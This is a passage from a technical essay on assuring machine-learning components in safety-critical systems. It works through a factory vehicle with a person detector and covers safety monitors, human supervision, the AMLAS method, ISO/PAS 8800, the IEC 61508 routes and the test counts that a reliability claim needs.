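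For example, a network might choose the vehicle's speed on a fenced route, while ordinary software keeps that speed between 0.3 and 0.8 metres per second. The team would have to show that every speed in that range is safe. They would also have to show that every sequence of those speeds is safe, because switching rapidly between the two extremes might shake a pallet loose.

The claim becomes impractical when the AI can do many things, because nobody can list all the action sequences open to a system that plans routes and operates doors and lifts. The claim can also fail because of how people use the AI's output. Suppose the pallet-counting network also summarises the maintenance log. It has no connection to the brakes, but a technician might skip a brake inspection because the summary lists no problems. Adelard gives logs and diagnostics as examples of AI uses that look independent of safety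 but may affect it through the people who read them.

Even a successful claim of this kind does not justify using AI. As Adelard points out, a random number generator with the same limits on its output would be equally safe. The team must also show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative.

### Claiming that other parts of the system prevent the hazard

For most safety-related uses, some outputs of the AI could lead to harm, so the argument relies on a safety monitor to detect the danger and bring the system to a safe state. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, set out what a team must show when a monitor can take control away from an AI and give it to older, conventional control software:

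1. The monitor detects that the system is leaving its permitted limits and hands over before the situation becomes unsafe.
2. The conventional software can avoid an unsafe state from that point on.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the conventional software fail.

Whether a fallback works often depends on how much time there is to switch to it. A chemical tank that takes ten minutes to overheat leaves time for a handover, whereas a vehicle two metres from a person may not. Finding a suitable fallback can also be difficult. Adelard observes that conventional software can rarely do the AI's job, since the team would otherwise have used it. The usual options are to stop or to hand over to a person. Unlike an aircraft, the factory vehicle can stop almost anywhere.

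Adelard distinguishes monitors by whether they watch the AI's environment, its internal state or its outputs.

An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the operating domain. This is simple for conditions that an instrument can measure, such as the brightness of the aisle. Checking whether an image resembles the training data is much harder. Methods that do this have to learn what is normal from the training data, so gaps in the data affect them too. If a network has never learned to distinguish a kneeling person from the pallet beside them, a monitor that relies on the same learned features may treat the image as a familiar picture of an aisle with pallets.

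Adelard advises against relying heavily on such methods and suggests adapting the surroundings instead. The factory could install more lamps and have a light meter stop the vehicle if they fail. It would then not need a monitor that can recognise a badly lit image.

A monitor of the model's internal state, which Adelard calls a health monitor, looks for signs that the model is uncertain. It might use the confidence scores, or check whether the answer changes when the image changes slightly. But these signs usually come from the same parameters as the answer, so if the network gives a kneeling person a very low score, that score indicates high confidence that nobody is there. A monitor trained separately on the detector's past misses, like the one Zimmermann and colleagues tested, can catch more misses, but it is also a trained network and would need its own justification.

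A behaviour monitor compares the AI's outputs with fixed limits, so it need not share the model's weaknesses. Tighter limits are easier to check but make the AI less useful. A monitor works best when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to check. If an AI proposes delivery routes, for example, an ordinary program can reject any route that uses a closed gate. The AI can be wrong most of the time as long as the program rejects every bad route.

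Unfortunately, "nobody is there" is a perfectly acceptable output for a person detector, and no limit on outputs will reveal that it is false. The monitor needs its own way of perceiving the person. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make this the central problem for AI in vehicles and similar machines. They compare eight arrangements, of which these four show the main differences:

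| Arrangement | If the AI misses a person | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI perceives and acts alone | Nothing else protects the person | No |
| Conventional software checks the AI's actions against the AI's own picture of the surroundings | The person is missing from that picture too, so the check passes | No |
| Two different AI systems contribute to the picture, and conventional software checks the actions | The check works if the other system saw the person | Weakly |
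| A conventional backup has its own way of sensing danger | The backup can still act | Yes, for the hazards it covers |

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a pair of AI systems only modest credit, because some situations are hard for every system and engineers cannot assume that the two fail independently.

A conventional backup may cover only some hazards, and its reactions tend to be crude. For example, a car that brakes hard for every cardboard box is unpleasant to ride in and may cause accidents behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying nuclear power stations, where a limitation system sits between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown. The limitation system corrects many problems early, so the shutdown is rarely needed, but the safety argument depends on the shutdown. An AI could serve as the limitation system, since a moderate failure rate would cause more shutdowns but no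 loss of protection.

### People as the safeguard

Where no monitor is good enough, teams often propose a human supervisor. Adelard describes three arrangements, in which the AI acts only when asked, needs a person's approval for important decisions, or acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Only the last suits a vehicle that reacts to people many times an hour.

A supervisor needs enough time to intervene, and the time available depends on how quickly the hazard develops. Suppose the vehicle travels at two metres per second and an alert supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button. The vehicle covers four metres before it starts to brake, so even a well-trained supervisor cannot protect someone who steps out three metres ahead.

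The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the AI. A screen showing the people the network has detected cannot reveal anyone it missed. Live video could, but a supervisor watching ten vehicles at once is unlikely to notice. Adelard adds that operators should know the system's current state and any recent changes to it. AI-generated explanations help only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and Adelard says current methods do not achieve this.

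Finally, the supervisor must know the work well enough to suspect an error and know what to do next. Someone may have to investigate, find the cause and correct it, but stopping the vehicle should not wait for this. Adelard notes a conflict with the reasons companies often adopt AI, which are to increase throughput or to employ less skilled staff. Both reduce the time or knowledge available for catching the AI's mistakes.

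People may rely too much on AI because they assume it works equally well in all conditions, or because they doubt their own ability to do a difficult task. They may also have learned to trust it on easy cases, or before conditions changed. People can rely on AI too little as well. After many false alarms, operators may ignore a real alarm, and a few early mistakes on tasks that look simple can persuade experienced staff to disregard the AI altogether.

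Accidents provide evidence of overreliance. Ladkin describes at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle, a truck in one case and a metal guardrail in the other, and the driver did not react. The drivers were supposed to be monitoring the system, as was the operator in Tempe. These cases show that telling people to pay attention is not enough, but they cannot show how often supervisors fail, because accident reports omit the cases in which a driver brakes in time. A team that wants to claim a success rate for its supervisors has to measure it, for instance by staging detection failures at random over whole shifts, with nobody at risk, and counting how many the supervisors catch.

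Teams often neglect the work surrounding the AI. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects from their own university's research programme on autonomous systems. Only one, on AI for an ambulance service, had used an established method to study that work, including its tasks, people and organisation. The others may have had good reasons not to, since some addressed narrow technical questions. But if safety researchers rarely study who will be on shift and what else they have to do, a manufacturer under time pressure is likely to assume a supervisor who does not exist in practice.

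Human supervision should therefore not be the only protection against a collision, though it can support a claim about slower hazards.

### Claiming that the AI removes more risk than it adds

Sometimes nothing can prevent every hazard from the AI, but the system is still safer with the AI than without it. Adelard gives the example of a robot that spares a worker from exposure to radiation. AI might also perform a safety task better than existing equipment, or do one that nobody could do before.

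The team has to estimate the risk without the AI and the risk with it, including new hazards and the danger involved in recovering from failures. Showing that the AI lowers the risk isn't enough to pass the ALARP test, because a second scanner might lower it further at a reasonable cost.

Such a comparison can come out against the network. To take invented figures, suppose the factory's vehicles make 40 hard stops a year with the scanner alone, and one hard stop in 20 spills a load. That is two spills a year. The network slows the vehicles early enough to prevent 30 of these stops, but its false alarms cause 60 new ones. The total rises to 70 stops, or 3.5 spills a year, so the network makes the factory more dangerous even though it prevents most of the original stops. If it slowed the vehicles gently when it detected somebody, the false alarms might only delay the vehicles.

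As with retraining, an overall improvement can hide a greater danger to one group, such as workers who kneel. Benefits can also disappear over time. Adelard suggests using AI as a second check on an operator's decisions, but warns that the operator may come to depend on it and lose the skill to work without it.

If several small machines all run the same network, one fault can affect all of them on the same day. Another supposed benefit, that replacing one large machine with several small ones reduces the harm from a single failure, may therefore not hold.

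The greatest difficulty in claiming a net benefit is obtaining a credible figure for how often the AI fails. A team that relies on a conventional monitor does not need this figure, because it can assume the worst about the AI.

### The claim for the factory vehicle

The vehicle is easier to discuss with some numbers, which are again invented. It travels at 2 metres per second, its scanner and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and it then slows by 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the response plus the braking distance:

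stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 2 metres per second this gives 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres, and at 1 metre per second, 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres. If the scanner covers the four metres ahead, the vehicle can stop at either speed for someone already standing in the aisle. If someone steps out from between the racks 1.5 metres ahead, it can stop in time only at the lower speed. A real calculation would add a margin for measurement errors and the person's movement.

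The team cannot claim that failure of the AI can be tolerated because, if nothing else intervened, a vehicle carrying pallets could injure someone the network fails to detect. Fencing off the whole route would make the claim true, but then the vehicle would not need to detect people.

A claim of net benefit also looks weak. The obvious alternative is a vehicle that has no camera and slows to 1 metre per second at each opening. To show that a vehicle with the network is safer at full speed, the team would have to prove that the network almost never misses anyone who is about to step out. The team's best evidence so far is that the network missed 12% of the people in 800 images.

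The remaining claim, that other parts of the system prevent the hazard, suits the vehicle well. The scanner stops the vehicle for any obstacle, so it does not need to recognise a person. Conventional speed control, triggered by markers in the floor, limits the vehicle to 1 metre per second near the openings. Someone could still step out less than 0.8 metres ahead of the vehicle, so railings at the openings make people walk along the edge of the aisle, in the scanner's view, before they can cross.

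The network may only ask the vehicle to slow down. It cannot raise the speed limit, release the brakes or switch off the scanner. This puts it at usage level C, and the claim might read: "Whatever the network outputs, the scanner, brakes, speed limits and railings prevent the vehicle from driving into a person in the main aisle." To support it, the team needs to show that:

- the conventional equipment meets its SIL even if the network misses everyone;
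- a fault in the network or its computer cannot disable that equipment;
- slowing down for false alarms creates no serious new danger.

People can still undermine the claim. Workers who see the vehicle slow down for them every day may start stepping out closer to it, so the scanner would have to trigger the brakes more often than the team assumed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when an assumption behind the argument no longer holds. A suitable indicator for the vehicle is the number of times the scanner triggers the brakes each week. If that number rises, the team should find out why before someone gets hurt.

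This design makes trips take longer because the vehicle slows at every opening. The accountable manager may ask to remove the speed limit, arguing that the camera has worked well for months. Even if that means changing only one number in a settings file, it would make the network part of the safety function, at level A1. The team would then need a new safety argument, with evidence strong enough to support a SIL for the network.

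### Whether the component needs its own assurance

Winther and Fredriksen would approve of the vehicle's design. They distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and think researchers concentrate too much on the first. They argue that testing alone cannot provide the confidence that a safety-critical component requires, so engineers who want to assure the AI itself must understand or restrict its inner workings. This rules out many of the most capable models or limits what they can do. If a conventional safety function protects people, the AI's capability does not have to be limited, and it may even keep learning during operation. Its mistakes will trigger the safety function and interrupt the work, which is a problem of reliability rather than safety.

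Other researchers try to justify the component itself. Winther and Fredriksen describe one method for this, AMLAS, developed by researchers at the University of York and elsewhere. A team using it works through six stages and produces a safety argument for a machine learning component alongside the component itself. One reason to justify the component is that some hazards have no conventional safeguard. Another is that even a well-protected component has to be reasonably good. Adelard points out that an AI that is almost never right is not worth installing, even in a system that can tolerate every failure.

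Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the trustworthiness perspective, which relies on the AI's own qualities, from the dependability perspective, which relies on simpler safeguards. They strongly favour the dependability perspective. Engineers have traditionally justified critical components by understanding almost completely how they work, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for trained models. But they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, on which a safety argument can give the AI no, some or full credit. They accept that both are needed when a safeguard must itself use AI to perceive its surroundings.

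The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether conventional equipment can detect the hazard. Winther and Fredriksen choose examples where it can. In one, a car stays in its lane by following a cable buried in the road, which is a sound idea for a factory but not for a country's road network. They concede that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving. They also exclude interaction between people and AI, so they do not consider workers who become careless because the AI usually works.

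Both situations could occur on the same factory floor. In the open aisle, the scanner only has to detect that something is there, and Winther and Fredriksen's approach works. But if a plastic strip curtain hangs across a doorway on the route, the scanner would treat it as an obstacle and stop the vehicle every time. If the engineers switch the scanner off there, only the network protects someone standing in the doorway, so the argument needs strong evidence about the network. It would probably be better to replace the curtain with an automatic door.

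With the door in place, the team still has to justify installing the camera. It could run the vehicles for several weeks with the camera and several weeks without, and compare the number of hard stops. This would be much easier than proving that the network almost never misses a person.

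## Justifying trust in the component, including one built by others

The team could find out whether the network had helped by comparing hard stops with and without the camera, but only after weeks of driving. To decide beforehand how far to rely on the network, the team needs an argument about the network itself, one that starts from what could go wrong in the factory and ends with properties an engineer can measure on a set of images.

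### The six stages of AMLAS

The York method AMLAS is one way to build this argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the documents that a team produces at each of the method's six stages and the claim that they support.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated requirements in the stated environment |
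| Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Measurable requirements on the model, checked by experts or in simulation | The measurable requirements capture the intent of the allocated ones |
| Data | The requirements on the model | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checks | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| Learning | The requirements on the model, development data and internal test data | The model, a development log and internal test results | The team developed the model soundly |
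| Verification | The model, its requirements and data its developers have not seen | Verification results and a log of the tests | The model meets each requirement on new inputs |
| Deployment | The model, the system around it and realistic operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of expected errors | The component still meets its requirements in the finished system and in use |

The scope stage links the component to the system's hazards. A safety requirement allocated to the component should make sense for any technology, and it can be less demanding if other equipment or a person also guards against the hazard. AMLAS assumes that this requirement is correct and leaves its justification to the safety case for the whole system. A flawless AMLAS argument can therefore miss a hazard that the system's engineers never listed, such as the pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk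 in Tempe.

Next, the team translates the allocated requirement into numbers that a tester can check. It must set requirements for performance (how often the model is right) and robustness (how well it works on inputs that differ from its training data). The numbers should reflect the consequences of errors. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30, but both errors count the same in a plain accuracy figure.

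In the data stage, the team specifies four properties: relevance to the place of use, completeness over the conditions there, accuracy of the labels, and balance between groups. Hawkins and colleagues give examples of how much these matter. One model for detecting acute kidney failure had very high reported accuracy, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. In a study of retinal disease, a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels from a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists settled through adjudication.

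The developers build candidate models with the development data and compare them on the internal test data. Other people assemble the verification data and look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They hide the images from the developers, because developers who know which images defeat the model can find a version that gets those images right but keeps the underlying weakness.

Developers can also train a model to avoid a known hazard. Habli and colleagues describe a model that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change of dose can cause serious harm. The model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for sudden changes to the training objective and gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. The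 rate fell to 8%, still almost three times the clinicians' rate.

Verification can include mathematical proof as well as tests. For example, a proof might establish that the network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. That reveals little about how the network performs in rain, so the team has to relate such results to conditions people would recognise. Habli and colleagues also describe tests of image classifiers in increasing haze. The best model on clear images was not always the best in thick haze, so a team that chooses its model on clear images may choose the wrong one.

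In deployment, the rest of the system can compensate for some of the component's errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images, in a car that uses the majority result from several images. If the errors were independent, the majority result from five images would be right 94% of the time. But errors in successive images of a motionless worker are not independent, so the team has to test whole sequences.

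AMLAS focuses on models trained on labelled examples before they go into use, which suits the person detector. It sets out what a team should justify but not how much evidence is enough. Many of its claims use the word "sufficient", and a team needs the competence discussed earlier to decide what that means for a given factory.

### Tracing a harmful output to its cause

ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance for carmakers, adds a way to trace an error back to its root cause, such as a shortage of certain training images. The root cause leaves the AI with an insufficiency, a weakness that may stay hidden until a triggering condition exposes it. The AI then makes an error, which can violate a safety requirement of the vehicle.

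Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI of a self-driving car with a camera and a network that detects stop signs. The car's engineers derive requirements for the network from the number of missed signs that would be tolerable per 1,000 miles. The network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also not report nonexistent signs, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

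Suppose this car drives past a stop sign in heavy rain. The root cause could lie in the specification, the data or the model.

The specification combines the three requirements into one number, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score depends on how many signs a detector finds, how many false alarms it makes and how accurately it draws its boxes. On the usual definition, a detector that finds only 90% of the signs but makes no false alarms scores 0.90, so it would pass even though the car needs 95%. Hawkins does say that the team must justify the threshold against all three original requirements, and 0.90 fails that check. The AMLAS guidance, also led by Hawkins, warns against relying too much on a single measure. A separate limit for each kind of error would be easier to defend.

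The data could also be at fault. The network must cope with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, one image of each combination would require over 74,000 images, and the dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations cannot occur, but the dataset is bound to have gaps. In the example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and use generative AI to add more. They check a sample for realism, but the network may still learn something about artificial rain that does not hold for real rain, in which case the added images would cause a new insufficiency.

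Finally, the model may have a limit the developers already know about. Testers add artificial haze to the images, and the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to the middle of the haze scale. If the car may meet thicker fog than that, the developers have to report the limit to the car's engineers, who could add another sensor or, as Hawkins suggests, restrict the car to lighter fog.

The chain is useful because each cause needs a different remedy. More pictures of rain will not help if the specification allows the detector to miss one sign in ten. But an engineer cannot find the cause by inspecting the network's parameters and usually has to experiment, for example by testing the network separately on real and artificial rain.

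### From a spilled load to requirements on images

The factory vehicle's main safety claim holds whatever the network outputs, because the scanner, brakes, speed limits and railings prevent collisions. The camera's smaller safety role is to prevent hard stops that spill loads near people. The figures below are invented.

The earlier rate without the camera was 40 hard stops and two spilled loads a year. The team wants no more than one spill a year, which at that rate allows 20 hard stops. In 10 of the 40 cases, the person appears too late for the camera to help, so the network has to prevent 20 of the other 30 hard stops, or 67%. The team asks for 80% to leave a margin.

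A stop from 1 metre per second is gentle enough to keep the load in place, so the vehicle has to slow from 2 metres per second to 1 before the person enters the scanner's four-metre field. If it slows by 0.5 metres per second every second, this takes 3 metres:

(2² − 1²) / (2 × 0.5) = 3 metres.

The vehicle travels another metre in the half second before it responds. It must therefore receive the request to slow when the person is at least 8 metres away (4 + 3 + 1). The team can now write requirements at each level:

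| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | On at least 80% of approaches to a person who is in view in time, the vehicle slows to 1 metre per second before the person is within 4 metres |
| Detector: performance | On at least 80% of approaches, the detector finds the person in three successive images between 12 and 8 metres away |
| Detector: robustness | It does so separately for people who stand, walk, kneel or are half hidden, on both the day and the night shift |
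| Detector: false alarms | It causes at most one unnecessary request to slow per hour |
| Data: relevance | The images come from the vehicle's camera model, at the height at which the vehicle carries it |
| Data: completeness | They cover all eight combinations of posture and shift |
| Data: accuracy | Labellers mark every visible person, including someone whose legs alone show under a pallet |
| Data: balance | The test set has as many approaches to kneeling people as to walking people, though kneeling is rarer at work |

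The detection requirements are stated per approach rather than per image, because each failed approach leads to one hard stop, however many images it spans. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle takes two seconds to go from 12 to 8 metres. At ten images a second, the detector has 20 images in which to find the person three times in a row. A detection rate for single images is a poor predictor of how often the detector will succeed on an approach.

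### A written argument for the detector

Suppose for now that the manufacturer trained the detector itself and kept full records. The argument could then look like this:

| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| With the camera, the vehicles brake hard for people at most 20 times a year | This follows if all the claims below hold | The rows below |
| Slowing in time on 80% of approaches is enough | 0.8 × 30 = 24 hard stops prevented, which leaves 16 | The scanner's log for the past year |
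| The detector finds people in time on 80% of staged approaches, in each posture and on each shift | Its developers had not seen these approaches | Verification results for each condition |
| **Weakest step:** approaches during normal work are no harder than the staged ones | Otherwise the test results would not apply to normal work | The shift supervisor's list of situations; a month of recordings |
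| The team developed the detector soundly | Sound development makes weaknesses that the tests missed less likely | Data requirements, data log and development log |
| The finished vehicle slows in time after a detection | A detection without a response prevents nothing | Timed tests with the network installed |
| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | The results apply only to those conditions and that network | A light meter, a locked version of the network and a weekly count of hard stops |

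The marked step is weak because the approaches that end in hard stops are not typical. Most people move aside when they notice the vehicle. Those who do not may be kneeling, facing away or absorbed in their work, and some of them are also harder to detect. Suppose 20 of the 30 avoidable hard stops involve kneeling people, and the detector finds half of these people in time and 80% of the others. It then prevents 10 + 8 = 18 hard stops, which leaves 22 a year and makes the top claim false. Testing each posture separately guards against this case, but people can also be hard to detect for reasons nobody has listed.

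Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in argument templates that Adelard wrote for Britain's defence laboratory, would call this step a substitution, because it replaces a claim about one thing (normal work) with a claim about something supposedly equivalent (staged approaches). They attach a "side claim" to each step of an argument to state why the step is valid. They admit that people often leave side claims out of the outline for brevity, but say that a real safety case has to spell them out and justify them. That is good advice, since engineers rarely write down the assumption most likely to be wrong here.

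The team can accept this weak step because the scanner still stops the vehicle when the network misses someone, and the weekly count would show if hard stops were more frequent than expected. If the network were the only protection, the same weakness could kill someone before anyone noticed it.

### When someone else trained the network

In reality, the engineers downloaded the detector. They can still do much of what AMLAS asks, but some of the evidence does not exist or stays with the makers:

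| Stage | What is missing | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any consideration of this vehicle by the network's makers | The team's own hazard analysis and a narrower operating domain |
| Safety requirements | The requirements the makers worked to, if they had any | The team's own requirements, written as if for a new detector |
| Data | What the training images contained, who labelled them and which situations were rare | Supplier documents, and local images chosen to expose likely gaps |
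| Learning | Why the makers chose this design and what they rejected | A comparison of several available networks on the same local images |
| Verification | Assurance that the makers did not train on the public test images | Images recorded in the factory and never published |
| Deployment | Known faults, assumptions about hardware and warning of changes | Tests on the vehicle's own computer, a fixed version and a contract |

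Supplier documents are the easiest replacement to obtain, and they may list the training datasets, which the team can then examine. Hawkins and colleagues discuss JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian videos with extensive labels and a wide range of postures but a limited range of road crossings. A team that reuses such data has to explain why the data suit the new setting and may have to recheck the labels. If the documents do not mention kneeling people, the vehicle's engineers should assume that the training images contained none until tests suggest otherwise.

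Local test data do the most to make up for the missing training records. Nobody outside the factory has its recordings, so the network cannot have learned from them, whereas its makers may have trained it on any public image. But the team could also have used the training records to decide where to look for weaknesses. Without them, the team has to guess at weaknesses from what it knows about other networks and the factory, and it should expect to test more conditions.

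Further training on local images restores only part of the record. In the BSI example, the developers start with a network from a self-driving truck and train it on their own images of signs. Hawkins justifies reusing the network on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. The data requirements apply to the new images, but the network also keeps what it learned from the truck's images, including any accidental cues. The same would be true of the vehicle's detector after training on factory video.

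A narrower operating domain reduces the number of things to prove. If the team uses the camera only on the day shift, the eight combinations of posture and shift become four. The limit has to be enforced, for example by a light meter that switches off the camera's requests in poor light, because a sentence in the manual does not stop anyone from using the vehicle at night. The team can then no longer count on the camera to prevent hard stops at night, and may also have to lower the vehicle's speed during those hours.

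A fixed version keeps the test results valid. The team can store the downloaded file and have the vehicle check at every start that it is unaltered. Keeping the version fixed is harder when the supplier runs the model on its own computers, so the contract matters. It could oblige the supplier to give 60 days' notice of any change, keep the old version available during that time and report known failures. The notice gives the team time to repeat its tests, though it does not make the new version safe. The makers of a model that is free to download usually make no such promises.

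The written argument therefore loses its row about sound development, and its top claim has to name the version and the day shift. The argument then depends more on the remaining rows, especially the weakest one, because an overlooked weakness is more likely without a record of careful development. The team could ask an outsider to stage extra approaches to try to defeat the detector. The known result of 88% on 800 images cannot replace these tests, since it counts single images and averages over postures and lighting.

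This seems a reasonable basis for trusting a network that can only request that the vehicle slow down. It would be a poor basis if the network had to prevent collisions by itself, because none of the replacements shows how it behaves in situations that neither the team nor the outsider thought to stage.

### The routes for existing software in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives three options for existing software. Route 1 relies on development that followed the standard, Route 2 on proof from earlier use, and Route 3 on a later assessment.

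Whichever route the team takes, the software needs a safety manual. According to the assessors' checklist from The 61508 Association (2023), the manual must cover the exact configuration, the assumptions behind safe use, outstanding issues and how the software handles faults. It must also define the competence an engineer needs to build the software into a product. The supporting evidence can come from the supplier or from the team that uses the software, so the lack of a supplier's manual does not by itself rule the software out.

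A general-purpose model, such as a large language model or a network that describes any image, is the worst fit for Route 1. Its makers did not build it for a particular safety function, so they could not have derived its requirements from one. Codethink, a software company, points out that the part of the standard covering software assumes development for a defined purpose.

Route 2 is hard to satisfy even for a model with millions of users, because the specification IEC published in 2016 sets strict conditions. It covers only SIL 1 and 2. The team must document every combination of inputs that the claim covers and that will occur in the new use. These combinations must have occurred in the earlier use "with the same relative frequency". The hardware and the pattern of demands must also be identical. Millions of conversations about recipes and homework therefore provide almost no evidence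 of how the model will handle reports of near misses in a factory.

IEC suggests dividing the inputs into groups mathematically, which works for a temperature reading between 0 and 100 degrees but not for images of kneeling people. The specification also states that proof from earlier use may be difficult when the inputs are analogue data.

Record-keeping is another obstacle, because the 61508 Association expects assessors to see how many copies of known versions were in use, for how many hours, and with which faults. If a supplier changes its model every few months, the hours of use are split between versions. The checklist allows an unbroken series of releases to count together, but only with a quantitative justification, which would be hard to write because retraining can change behaviour anywhere in a network.

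Route 3 comes closest to what the vehicle's engineers are doing with their detector. It requires them to specify what the detector must do in the new application, identify credible ways it could fail and design protection against them. These steps resemble the AMLAS exercise. But the route also requires a design specification precise enough to show compliance, and reviews and tests of all parts of the code. Engineers cannot extend those reviews and tests to a network's learned parameters.

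Unneeded functions cause a further problem under Route 3. The team has to remove them, disable them, separate them from the safety function or test extensively that they do not interfere with it. If a person detector also recognises bicycles, the team can name that extra function and ignore it. But almost everything a general-purpose model can do is unneeded, and nobody has a complete list of its functions.

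Linux, too, is general-purpose software that thousands of people wrote without following a safety standard. In a mailing-list post, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ladkin (2024) argued that nobody could use it for safety functions, because it had neither a useful method of statistical evaluation nor a development process that followed such a standard. Nine months later, exida's *Codethink Announces World’s First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025) reported that exida had accepted Codethink's safety argument for its version of Linux, for uses up to SIL 3.

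This suggests that an unsuitable history need not rule software out permanently. But engineers can read Linux's source code and write down what each function should do, while the makers of a general-purpose model can do neither for its parameters, even if they publish them.

### Newer structures for general-purpose models

Two recent proposals try to give such models a place in a safety case. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, by Habli and colleagues, divides the safety case into connected modules. An ethical argument at the top covers who benefits and who bears the risk. Below it, an argument about the whole system deals with hazards, people and safeguards. The system argument rests on arguments about individual models. AMLAS provides the pattern for models with a specific purpose, and general-purpose models have a separate pattern. A link connects the two arguments when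 a specific-purpose model builds on a general-purpose one.

The general-purpose pattern requires an argument, for each worrying capability, that either the model cannot use it to cause an unacceptable outcome or controls reduce the risk. The developers of the most advanced models have mostly applied this kind of reasoning to extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Habli and colleagues say these patterns are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny.

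Suppose the factory uses a language model to write incident reports from camera footage. The supplier might have excellent evidence that the model will not help anyone make a weapon. That evidence belongs in the general-purpose module and does not show whether the model notices a near miss with a forklift. The manufacturer has to supply the argument about incident reports itself. The main benefit of BIG here is that an assessor would see the gap, with a full module from the supplier next to an empty one.

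The ethical module also includes a claim, absent from AMLAS, that no group bears risk without any benefit. Faster deliveries benefit the factory's owner, while the workers who kneel behind pallets bear more of the danger if the detector tends to miss them. An argument based on the average number of accidents could leave out this imbalance.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what each claim must state than on how modules fit together. It reviews 112 studies and identifies three common weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without defining how safe the baseline was. Many did not say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. A third of the studies were preprints and some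 were not about AI, so these findings describe the literature better than industry practice.

Their templates respond to these weaknesses by requiring each claim to state its comparator or threshold, the quality of its evidence, and the events that require a new check. The last requirement matters most for general-purpose models, because suppliers may update them without notice.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might be unable to do something dangerous. The surrounding system may prevent it, as when a model has no connection to industrial equipment, or the model may tend to refuse. A claim that relies on the surrounding system still holds after the model is updated, provided nobody changes the connections. Engineers have to retest a claim that relies on refusal with every new version, so they should prefer physical or software limits wherever they can impose them.

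Their catalogue also includes some weak forms of reasoning, such as arguing that a system is safe because it resembles another safe system. They add that the team must show that differences in scope or data do not distort the comparison. This step needs more support in the BSI example, where the truck's network becomes the starting point for the car's.

For the incident reports, a claim in this style might read: "On footage from the main aisle, version 3 of the model omits no more staged near misses than the shift supervisors do. It cannot delete or alter footage. This claim lapses when the version changes." Before using this claim, the team would have to measure how many near misses the supervisors omit. It would also need a way to detect version changes. Running the same test clips every morning would reveal some changes, but a supplier that lets the factory keep a fixed version is a better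 choice.

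## What test results can and cannot justify

To compare a language model with the shift supervisors, the team has to decide how many staged near misses are enough. The same question arises for the vehicle's detector. Suppose the detector finds the person in all of 100 staged approaches. A detector that misses one person in 50 would get the same result about 13% of the time, so the result is weak evidence even for the modest claim that the detector misses fewer than one person in 50.

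### How many tests a claim needs

Let an encounter be an occasion on which the vehicle would hit somebody unless something stopped it, and let p be the probability that the detector misses the person in an encounter. The probability of a pass is then 1 − p, and the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants so many tests that a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

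(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of tests:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians say that n passes support the limit p at 95% confidence. This does not mean that the detector has a 95% probability of being better than the limit. That probability would also depend on what the team had reason to believe before testing.

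Running 3/p tests is enough only if none of them fails. A team that decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7/p tests, and one that tolerates two needs about 6.3/p. A team cannot discard a failed test as a fluke. If it retrains the network after a failure, it has to restart the count from zero, because the earlier passes came from a different network.

The formula also requires the tests to be independent and drawn at random from the conditions in which the vehicle will work. Six hundred approaches to the same worker in the same aisle on one afternoon are closer to one test repeated 600 times than to 600 independent tests.

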